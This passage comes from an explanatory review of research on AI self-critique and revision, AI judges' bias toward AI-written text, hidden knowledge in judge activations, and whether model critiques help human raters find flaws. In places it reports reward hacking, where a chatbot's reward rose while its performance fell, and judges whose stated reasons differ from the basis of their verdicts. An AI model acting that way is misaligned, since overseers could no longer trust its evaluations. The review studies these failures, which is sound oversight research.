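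For large models, revising with a critique appeared to beat a single direct revision, but only when the model chose the best of several critiques. Choosing among critiques takes extra computation, which could instead be used to generate more summaries. Revision with a selected critique did about as well as best-of-8, which used roughly the same amount of computation. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best seemed as good or possibly better. The results were noisy, but they give no reason to think that describing the flaw was the best use of the computation.

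This fits the positive CD gap on summaries, since direct revision with selection relies on the model's verdicts.

Later work has also examined whether self-critique justifies the extra computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested several methods on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, giving each method the same number of generated tokens. It found none significantly better than plain repeated sampling and six significantly worse, all of which had the model judge or rewrite its own output. On mathematics, by contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit self-critique step improved revision in most settings, for example from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of competition problems. Mathematical answers can be right or wrong, so this result is weak evidence about whether critiques improve a story.

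### Repairing unfaithful summaries

A model cannot repair an error it has not detected, so *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model to detect errors. This detector, MiniCheck, flags sentences in a summary that the source document does not support. A critic then identifies the faulty phrase, explains the error and suggests a fix, and a reviser makes the smallest edit needed.

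GPT-4 scored the summaries' factual consistency from 1 to 5. On one of the two test collections, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for these roles raised the score by 0.33 with all three steps and by 0.20 with direct revision. When the critic had to find the errors itself, the gain was only 0.04. That critic had learned to answer "no error" almost every time. Its feedback matched a human explanation of the error for 1% of faulty sentences, compared with 58% when MiniCheck first flagged suspicious sentences.

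As a critic, GPT-4 matched 76% of the human explanations on its own but only 61% with MiniCheck, which failed to flag some of the errors. A separate detector is therefore useful when the critic is bad at noticing errors, but it can make a critic that is good at noticing them worse. The scores for GPT-4's revisions are less trustworthy because GPT-4 was also the judge.

In *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization* (2025), Hu, Koppula and colleagues at Apple did without a separate detector. They had one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write several one-sentence summaries of each document, split them into claims, check each claim against the document and revise any summary with unsupported claims. They then trained the model to prefer a revision of the least faulty of its flawed drafts to its worst unrevised draft.

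The table shows how faithful the resulting summaries were according to MiniCheck, which was not used in training. Higher scores are better. XSum and CNNDM contain news articles, and SAMSum contains casual conversations.

| Method | XSum | CNNDM | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Critique and revise each new summary, without training | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.470 |
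| Train on the model's best and worst drafts, without revision | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| Train on revisions and worst drafts | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |

The method in the third row trains a writer on its own comparisons. It achieves about 40% to 60% of the full method's gain, so a large part of the benefit came from telling good drafts from bad ones. Revision accounts for the rest, but it helped much more by supplying training examples than by fixing individual summaries. Hu and colleagues suggest that training combines what the model knows about faithfulness across thousands of documents, while a single revision draws on only one document.

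One of their examples shows how a repair can go wrong. The original summary of an article about New Zealand's 2005 election falsely said that the Labour Party was one seat short of a majority. The revision removed this claim but called the result a tie, then gave the parties 50 and 49 seats. The trained model reported the seats correctly and mentioned no tie.

As in 2022, model size mattered. Training improved the model's 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions but made the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions considerably less faithful.

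Hu and colleagues also had six people compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's on 80 XSum articles. For faithfulness, the trained model won 24% of comparisons, lost 1% and tied 75%, a win rate of 61.5% when each tie counts as half a win. Raters were told to record a tie whenever both summaries contained an unsupported claim, so a tie did not mean that both were faithful. For general quality, the trained model won 31% and lost 28%. This is good evidence that a model can use its own critiques to make fewer factual errors, but not that readers will like its summaries better overall. The raters did not see summaries that the untrained model had critiqued and revised, so the evidence for the smaller gain from that method comes only from automatic scores.

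### What a critic adds to a second attempt

A revised text may be better because the model had another try. A fair test of a critique therefore compares revision with the critique to revision without it, and weak critics can fail this test. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 compared revised summaries with the originals. Summaries revised without a critique won 77.6% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Those revised using critiques from Llama 2 7B won 63.4% of the time, and those using critiques from the larger Llama 2 70B won 68.3%.

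Yu and colleagues then trained critics by rewarding critiques that led to preferred revisions. Training raised the 7B critic to 77.4%, which only matched the result with no critique. The best trained critic reached 89.6%, so critiques can help, but one of the five critics got slightly worse at summaries with training.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative controls in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using a benchmark of writing tasks. They used Qwen3-8B as the writer and started the critic as a copy of it. They then trained the critic with rewards from a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, which checked whether each critique named a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The benchmark's automatic evaluator gave the first drafts an average score of 72.33 out of 100.

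| Feedback given to the writer | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| An untrained gpt-oss-120B's critique of this text | 1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this text | 2.78 |

About a third of the largest gain would have occurred without any critique. The rest seems to depend on what the critique says about the particular text, because using the same critic's comments on a different text gave worse results than using no comments.

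Bigger critics didn't necessarily help. When Kim and colleagues replaced an 8B critic with a 32B one, an AI judge rated the critiques higher, but the same 8B writer's revisions improved by only 0.09 points more on a 10-point scale. Replacing the writer with a 32B model while keeping the critique fixed added 0.31 points. The critiques of one martial-arts story show why. The writer added the rival and stronger mentor that the smaller critic suggested, but made only parts of the coordinated changes to the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue that the larger critic suggested.

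Stronger models seem to have more trouble finding flaws than repairing them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, ranging from essays and legal questions to mathematics, and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers against checklists. Over five rounds of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points, reaching 31.3%. When told which checklist items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points, reaching 98.4%. The second result exaggerates the value of ordinary feedback, because the models received the criteria used to score them, but it shows that they could make most of the repairs once they knew what was missing. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may notice more on their own.

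A model can also revise its writing using critiques from other copies of itself. In Li, Song and colleagues' *LLM Review* (2026), three copies of a model with different personas wrote short science-fiction stories, criticised one another's drafts and revised independently. With Llama 3.2 3B as the writer, GPT-4o's average scores on five criteria were between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 for single attempts and about 4.0 for the revised stories. Nine students gave the revised stories similar scores but did not rate the single attempts, so the evidence of improvement comes only from GPT-4o's scores. The method also takes about nine times as much computation as a single attempt, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with choosing the best of nine single attempts.

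### When the judge prefers AI prose

The main objection to claims of self-improvement is that most of these gains were judged by an AI, which may favour text like its own. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own text highly may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines it as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model.

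A broader bias towards AI writing can have much the same effect. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human-written stories from an online writing forum with 100 stories by five AI models. In a blind test, 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Their ratings were significantly higher for the AI stories on authenticity and elaboration, but did not differ significantly on the other nine qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a judge, scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven, and gave every AI story full marks on six, including originality and creativity.

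This is more precisely a bias towards AI text than self-preference, as Tutone and colleagues call it, because Llama had written none of the stories. Each story received only about 2.2 human ratings, which could hide modest differences. Over 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Some raters may therefore have compared AI stories with machine-translated human stories, which would make the two groups seem more alike.

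A bias like this does not automatically inflate self-improvement. If a judge adds half a point to everything a model writes, the bonus applies equally to the draft and the revision and cancels out. The trouble starts when revision makes the text more typical of what the judge likes:

measured gain = real gain + (bonus for favoured style × shift towards that style)

Suppose a judge gives a fully typical AI text a bonus of one point, and revision moves a draft from 50% to 80% typical without improving it. The draft's score will then rise by 0.3 points. More rounds of revision can keep raising the score until the text fully matches the style the judge favours.

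Some evidence suggests that revision does shift style in this way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than accuracy of meaning, and drew the text towards the reviser's usual way of writing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. The text soon almost stopped changing. At the least random setting, every abstract reached a version that the model returned word for word, after 2.6 rounds on average.

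Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge ten of these abstracts, and it preferred the final version every time. The revisions may well have been clearer, but a judge with a bias toward AI prose would have given the same verdicts, and no human readers checked them.

### Which controls answer the objection

The Llama result shows that using a different model as the judge may not be a sufficient remedy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly to them. In its own design, judges from several families rate writers from several families, so it can estimate a family bonus separately from writing quality. This helps with biases that differ between judges, but it would not remove a preference that all the judges share.

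*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* separates self-preference from ordinary misjudgement by comparing how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours a wrong answer to the same question from an equally capable model. A similar test for revision would have a second model of equal ability revise the same drafts. If the judge rewarded only its own revisions, and human readers saw no difference between the two sets, the apparent gain from self-revision would be suspect.

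Revision without a critique, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, is an easier control. Any revision by the same writer is likely to make the text more typical of that writer, so comparing two kinds of revision should cancel out some of the style bonus. The trained critic's 1.77-point lead over general advice is therefore harder to attribute to self-preference than its full 2.78-point gain. Style could still explain part of the lead if specific critiques prompt more rewriting. Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that both models ranked. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one judge, but both judges could share a bias toward AI prose.

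A blind human comparison addresses the objection most directly. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on revisions guided by their critic, and three students compared its writing with the original model's on 50 prompts. By majority vote, the trained model won 42, tied 5 and lost 3. It also beat a model trained the same way with critiques from the untrained gpt-oss-120B, by 35 to 7 with 7 ties. The second result suggests that people could also see the benefit of better critiques. But the students did not compare revisions made with and without a critique, so the estimate of that difference still depends on the automatic evaluator.

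## Can a model recognise poor text without being able to say what is wrong?

A critic can only help a writer or a rater with the faults it puts into words. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that their models' verdicts sorted summaries by quality better than the models' critiques did, and that larger models showed no clear sign of closing this critique-discrimination (CD) gap. At least three explanations are possible, and how much a better critic could achieve depends on which is right.

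### Three explanations and what each predicts

For supervision, the most worrying explanation is that the model has knowledge it does not express. If so, the missing information may be ordinary, like the video game in the story of the quiet king, and better training or more attempts should bring it out. Raters chose better summaries when they saw eight critiques of each instead of one, which fits this explanation.

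The quality being judged may also be hard for anyone to put into words, as the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose may be. Even a perfect critic would then struggle to explain the verdict. Saunders and colleagues concede that their approach cannot expose a problem that the model is unable to put into words, and that the CD gap could stay large despite much effort.

Finally, the discriminator may use cues unrelated to quality. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a labeler's writing style and predict that this labeler's answers tend to contain flaws. If the model gave this reason in a critique, it would write something like "This sounds like someone who makes mistakes", and a rater would rightly reject it. In the main experiment, models wrote the summaries, but they had learned by imitating labelers, so the summaries could still have contained traces of individual labelers'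 styles.

| Explanation | What should shrink the gap | Where the gap should be large |
|---|---|---|
| Unarticulated knowledge | Training the model to write better critiques | Where people can name the flaw but the model does not |
| Quality that resists words | Very little that a critic can do | Where skilled people also struggle to explain their judgements |
| Irrelevant cues | Removing the cues, or testing on unfamiliar writers | Where style or source predicts the ratings |

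The 2022 results do not show which of the three explanations is right, and all three could be partly true. The CD gap was also positive on 3-SAT, the logic task, where there were no labelers to recognise, so a gap can arise without that cue. The discriminator also beat the critiques at telling honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, but people who set out to mislead may write a little differently, and a discriminator could detect that difference.

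### Can stated criteria predict what people prefer?

If some qualities are hard to put into words, even a long list of good criteria should predict people's judgements less well than a model trained directly on those judgements. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. Their 42 prediction tasks cover mathematics, code, law, academic peer review, journalism, creative writing and humor. They used decisions that people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a project adopted a code change, and how many upvotes a joke received, rather than asking people to rate texts.

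For each task they built three models:

- The first uses only programs, which check things like whether code passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are arranged.
- The second adds criteria stated in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbling. An AI judge scores each text on each criterion, and a trained model combines the scores.
- The full model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the texts themselves, along with the criterion scores and people's decisions.

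The models are nested, meaning each should have access to at least as much information as the one before. Anything a program can check can also be described in words, and a description of the data cannot contain more information than the data itself. The verifiability gap is the improvement from adding stated criteria to programs. The articulability gap is the further improvement from training on the texts.

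Performance here means the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen other text. This is known as AUC, and guessing gives 0.5. To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues calculate how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the stated criteria can reproduce:

articulable share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

On a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, the criteria predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.665, and the full model achieved 0.792. The articulability gap is therefore 0.127. The articulable share, measured above the chance AUC of 0.5, is 0.165/0.292, or 57%.

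The articulability gap is related to the CD gap but measures something different. A critique can point to one sentence in one story, whereas the criteria are the same for every story. But the criteria model combines scores for over a hundred criteria, and a critique usually makes a single point. We therefore can't infer from an articulability gap how large the CD gap would be on the same texts.

### Missed criteria and false cues

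A gap would also appear if the researchers had missed the right criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria and drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had written for rubrics, professional guides and online communities. On the story task, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the AUC was levelling off at about 0.668.

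To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers judge how many animals remain uncaught by how often their traps still catch new ones. Let G be the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ the share of that round's proposals that were new. The criteria still undiscovered should then add at most about:

G × μ / (1 − μ)

This is the total that further rounds would add if each added μ times as much as the one before. If the last round added 0.01 and a quarter of its proposals were new, the remaining criteria would add about 0.003. The estimate assumes the search finds the most useful criteria first. Spangher and colleagues checked it by cutting their searches short at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the bound every time.

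However, the method can only account for criteria that this kind of search would eventually propose. No expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might name a criterion that the automated methods would never suggest.

False cues cause the opposite problem by making the full model look better than it should. A story may get more votes because of the time of day its author posted it. Horror prompts may attract both first-person stories and upvotes, which makes first-person narration look like a virtue. The researchers looked for such cues with statistical tests and an AI audit. They then deleted the cues from the texts, compared only texts that matched on the cue, or subtracted its estimated effect. The procedure detected all the cues they planted to test it, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones.

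On the story task, controlling for 70 suspect features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74, and it seemed to be still falling toward 0.73. If the criteria's score stays near 0.67, the gap shrinks by almost half and the articulable share rises from 57% to about 70%. Irrelevant cues would then account for much, but not all, of the apparent gap.

The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal AI judge would improve the criteria's predictions by at most 0.031 on any task. Combining the criterion scores differently made no difference. On the story task, the part of the full model's score that could not be reconstructed from the criteria was enough to close 85% of the gap. The full model had therefore learned something beyond the listed criteria, not just a better way to weigh them.

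### Which judgements are hardest to describe?

At least 85% of the predictable preference could be put into words in code, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61–85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Stated criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what was predictable in the votes on Reddit jokes, although the researchers had expected humor to be among the hardest to articulate.

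Gaps varied widely between tasks within the same domain. They reached 28% on some software tasks and 26% on some mathematics tasks. In creative writing, ordinary readers' votes showed a large articulability gap, but curated best-of lists showed none. If fiction were inherently hard to describe, the lists should have had a gap too. In peer review, the articulable share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

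Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares but cannot fully state. A more mundane explanation may be that people in a large crowd vote for many different reasons, some unrelated to quality. The researchers note that citation counts measure attention.

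Two annotators then looked at 50 texts per task that scored highly with the full model but not on the criteria. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty, which they could name but found hard to describe further. Some of the gap may come from what the AI judge has not read rather than from a limit of language. For example, a judge that reads one story cannot tell whether its idea is novel or appears on the forum every week, but a model trained on the forum might have learned this. A critic who knew the forum could easily write "this idea is common here".

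Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They reached that interpretation by ruling out alternatives, and tacit knowledge is only one possible explanation for what remains. Their results make it plausible that some of a crowd's taste in fiction is hard to put into words, but they are weaker support for this explanation of the 2022 gap. The 42 tasks did not include summarization, and a summary of a short passage usually fails in ways that are easy to state, such as naming the wrong parent or leaving out the video game.

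### What a judge's activations add to its score

If a model has knowledge it does not express, the network should contain some trace of it. Haldar and colleagues looked for one in the experiment described earlier, in which Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rated news summaries from the SummEval collection. They used sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

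Between 132 and 152 features near Gemma's output were ever active, depending on the criterion. Of these, 42 to 87 were active disproportionately often on summaries that the experts had rated either highly or poorly. When the researchers shuffled the expert ratings, only 2 to 5 features passed the same test, so chance does not explain the result. They then trained probes to predict the expert ratings from the 42 to 87 features.

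The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The middle column controls for the possibility that the probes only learned how the experts use the scale.

| Judge and criterion | Stated score | Refitted output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3, consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3, fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
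| Gemma 3, relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5, coherence | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5, consistency | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3.5, fluency | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5, relevance | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Of the probes' seven wins over the stated scores, the two on relevance are small enough to be noise, which leaves five clear ones.

How often a model matches the experts can depend heavily on how the experts use the scale. For fluency, their median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them 86% of the time. Gemma matched them 13% of the time and Qwen 25%, mostly because the models were too strict. Both models still tended to rank the more fluent summaries higher, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

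For the control, Haldar and colleagues trained a simple model on the same expert ratings but showed it only the probabilities that the judge had assigned to the five possible scores. This model can learn the experts' scale, but it has no access to the rest of the judge's network. On fluency, it closed about 80% of the gap in expert agreement between Gemma's stated scores and the probe, and about 70% for Qwen. The change from negative to positive agreement therefore comes mostly from learning the experts' scale.

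The coherence results are better evidence of hidden knowledge. Refitting the output barely helped Gemma and made Qwen worse, while the probes clearly outperformed both the original and refitted scores. But the refitting control had only five numbers to work with, while the probe had dozens. Some of the probe's lead may come from learning these experts' preferences from information about the text that the judge had encoded but did not treat as a sign of quality.

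Another risk is leakage between the training and test summaries. Sixteen summarization systems each summarised the same 100 articles, and the researchers did not keep any system or article out of training. A probe could therefore learn to recognise a system whose summaries usually get low ratings, much as the 2022 discriminator might have recognised a careless labeler.

Haldar and colleagues found that the article explains almost none of the variation in ratings and the system at most 31%. A predictor based only on the system would therefore have a correlation with the ratings of at most about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. That is too low to account for an agreement of 0.68 on coherence, but system identity could still contribute to it. A probe that used 13 surface properties, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached only 0.14 on coherence and did no better than chance on the other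 criteria. Crude style is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a neural network may identify a system from subtler features. Testing the probes on systems excluded from their training data would be a more direct check.

Even if the information is real, it may not be in a form that could become a critique. A small language model wrote descriptions of 81% of Gemma's selected features, using general web text. The descriptions mostly mention numbers, computer code or unrelated topics, and rarely writing quality, but they may miss what the features do when the model is judging. The experiment also compares activations with scores, not with critiques. It shows that an outsider can learn more about a summary's quality from the judge's activations than from its scores, but not that the judge could have named the flaw.

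### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges reach the right verdict but give the wrong reason. In its illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation. One reply offers sympathy and some tips, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives its bulleted list as the reason.

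On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the judges gave reasons that did not match a reference explanation for 5.6% to 59.0% of their correct verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, but that figure is probably too low because the model also wrote the reference explanations and decided what matched them. The next lowest was 11.7%, for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. Lai and colleagues accept that one preference may have several valid reasons, but answer that strong models rarely fail the test. That may be because strong models reason in similar ways.

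A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has the right reasons for its verdicts. The judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were right on 74.7% and 74.1% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, but gave mismatched reasons for 59.0% and 40.0% of their correct verdicts. The researchers then used each judge to train a chatbot. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at its tasks even as its reward rose. This result is consistent with RRM-32B rewarding irrelevant cues, but the two judges may differ in many other ways that could explain it.

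Training on verdicts alone can make the problem worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also its share of mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the model only if both the verdict and the reason were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of mismatched reasons fell to 29.2%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques for the same purpose. They had 60,000 comparisons, of which only 12,000 came with a critique that a person had written. From these they trained a helper model to list the key points that a good critique should make, and then to check which of them the judge's critique had covered. If the critique covers m points, omits u and misstates e, its score is:

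2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge received this score as a bonus only when its verdict was right. The helper also wrote key points for the other 48,000 comparisons, so the human critiques influenced training on many more examples than the ones they were written for.

Training with this bonus reduced unreliable critiques by about a third. They accompanied 17.1% of the correct verdicts by a version of Gemma 3 trained with the bonus, compared with 25.8% without it. Accuracy on the same benchmark hardly differed, at 77.7% with the bonus and 76.7% without it.

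Those failures are hard to attribute to qualities that can't be put into words, because people had described the qualities and the model learned to describe them too. The small change in accuracy is consistent with the model already having much of the relevant knowledge, but the training may also have taught it what human critics usually mention. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, decided which critiques were unreliable by comparing them with human ones, so a valid but unusual critique could have counted as a failure. Even the fully trained model's critiques scored only about 19 out of 100 for overlap with the human critiques.

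Neither study shows that a judge's stated reason produced its verdict. In the presentation example, the judge may have responded to the sympathy and then written about the bullets, which would be unarticulated knowledge. Or it may have responded to the bullets, in which case its critique accurately reports a bad reason. Removing the bullets and asking again would help distinguish these two cases. Human critiques have a similar weakness. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which reviewers formed an overall impression and then used explicit criteria to justify it. A judge trained to match such critiques learns to give reasons that people accept, but those may not be the reasons for its verdicts.

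## Do AI critiques help human raters find real flaws?

A critique is useful to a rater if it leads them to a real flaw, even if it doesn't explain the model's own verdict. Whether it does so depends on the rater as well as the model, because raters can overlook good critiques and accept bad ones. The most direct test of this on summaries still seems to be Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study.

### Eight critiques beside each summary

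Raters read a question about a passage, along with a summary that answered it, and wrote as many different critiques of the summary as they could. They had no time limit. The researchers chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,800 words, longer than those in the training data, because they expected help to matter more when there was more to read.

Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by the best model, with duplicates removed, sorted by validity score and with the scores displayed. These raters could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there. Each summary was written by the same model, by a person writing honestly, or by that same person with a planted flaw. The three kinds of summary, each rated with and without critiques, made six conditions. For each question, a different person worked in each condition.

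With AI critiques, raters found about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Raters found more flaws of every severity, but most of the additional ones were minor, and more of them were omissions than false statements.

Raters also found more flaws when they were shown more critiques. In an earlier version of the experiment, they found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight. They spent about six minutes on each summary in all three cases.

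### Why more critiques need not mean better judgement

These results would look much the same if the raters had just trusted the model. Assisted raters mostly submitted copies of the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the copies. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted raters found by themselves. If assisted raters submitted 50% more critiques in total than unassisted raters, they wrote only about a third of them themselves, roughly half as many as unassisted raters wrote. The model may already have listed the flaws they would have found, or they may have searched less carefully.

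A critique can also be valid without mattering much. In one published sample, a summary of the politician Mike Pompeo's views on human rights used "principals" instead of "principles". In eight attempts, the model produced five distinct critiques, all about this word. A rater accepted three of them, so counting valid critiques could make one spelling mistake look like a serious problem.

The lower ratings also don't independently confirm that the flaws were real, since someone who has just added three complaints to a list will probably give a lower rating whether or not the complaints are fair. The assisted raters saw critiques of every summary, including any flawless ones, and the raw counts don't show how many misleading critiques they accepted.

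Planted flaws solve part of this problem. Each misleading summary was of the kind described in section 2, with a hidden flaw such as contradicting a sentence deep in the passage or omitting an important detail. Its writer also wrote the critiques that a careful reader should make, usually just one. The writers later checked whether the raters had found the planted flaw and whether their other critiques were valid.

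| Result on misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first row is the best evidence that the critiques helped, because the flaw was there before any critic looked for it. Each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

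Assisted raters found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters, an increase of about two-thirds. Saunders and colleagues say "50% more often" in their list of contributions, which is closer to the increase of about 55% in valid critiques, from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary.

The nearly unchanged share of valid critiques is reassuring, but raters wrote more critiques with help, so they also wrote more invalid ones. If the shares apply to all critiques, raters wrote about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without help and 0.39 with it. That is roughly one additional invalid critique for every two additional valid ones. The increase in novel critiques is smaller than its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

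Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Because every misleading summary contained a flaw, the test measures how often raters find real flaws, but not how often critiques persuade them to mark down a sound summary. To test that, researchers would need summaries known to be sound, which are much harder to obtain because the writer of a good summary can't prove that it has no flaws.

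### Choosing the better of two summaries

Finding flaws is only part of a rater's job. Training on human preferences usually requires raters to say which of two answers is better, and Saunders and colleagues first tried to help with this task. They used the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as a reference label and tested whether critiques brought a single rater's choice closer to that label.

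Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvements from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. Assistance made the comparisons faster, but measuring any effect on accuracy took so much labelling that the researchers gave up on this design and asked raters for critiques instead.

This result gets much less attention than the planted flaws, but it is closer to how developers would use the critiques. It doesn't prove that model critiques were useless for comparisons. The benefit may have been too small to detect, and because the attempt came early in the project, the critiques may have come from a weaker model than the one used in the later experiment.

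Mistakes by the panel might also explain the weak result, but only if raters share blind spots, which could distort the CD gap too. If each rater independently picks the better summary 85% of the time, a majority of five is right about 97% of the time. A lone rater would then agree with the panel in about 83% of cases, and a perfect one in about 97%. Even with random mistakes by the panel, that leaves plenty of room for critiques to show a benefit.

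However, human critiques did help on the same test, so the panel was reliable enough to detect some benefit. The simplest explanation is that the models' critiques were worse, which fits the finding that they were valid less often than human ones. Comparing summaries may also require a different kind of help, since valid critiques of both don't show which one is better.

### When the help changes the standard

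If assisted raters tend to accept a model's suggestions, their judgements become a poor standard for testing that model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how large this effect can be in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They preregistered their experiment (published the plan before collecting data) and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators. The annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations, for example by marking whether a speaker expressed mistrust of vaccines. These labels depend on interpretation, and unassisted annotators showed only low to medium agreement.

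Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York, choosing from 20 labels. Some worked alone, while others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. Other groups saw suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1 70B or worked on conversations from Boston. The suggested labels came without reasons, so the study tests how people respond to a model's verdicts, not its critiques.

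Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering an additional question about the quality of the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple test questions about as often as those without.

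GPT-4's suggestions greatly changed which labels annotators chose. Without help, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. With help, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data went from 4 excerpts to 19. A researcher who relied on the assisted labels would have concluded that this motive was common in the community rather than rare.

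Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which is higher when a model finds the labels people chose and lower when it adds others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The circularity is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a model marks 40 of 100 summaries as flawed, and unassisted raters also mark 40, but only 20 summaries are on both lists. For a single label:

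F1 = 2 × (summaries on both lists) / (summaries on the model's list + summaries on the raters' list)

The model's score is 2 × 20 / (40 + 40) = 0.50. Suppose the raters see the model's verdicts before deciding. They accept 12 of the 20 verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, and drop 8 of the 20 summaries that only they had marked. Their list now has 44 summaries, 32 of which are also on the model's list. The score rises to 2 × 32 / (40 + 44) = 0.76, although the model's verdicts are the same as before.

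The new labels could still be better than the old ones. A person with 20 labels to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. In the example, if the 12 accepted verdicts pointed to real flaws and the 8 dropped complaints were mistaken, then 0.76 is the fairer score. If the raters were merely deferring to the model, 0.50 is fairer. The labels alone don't show which is true. A known flaw is useful here because raters who defer to a critic will find it only if the critic finds it first.

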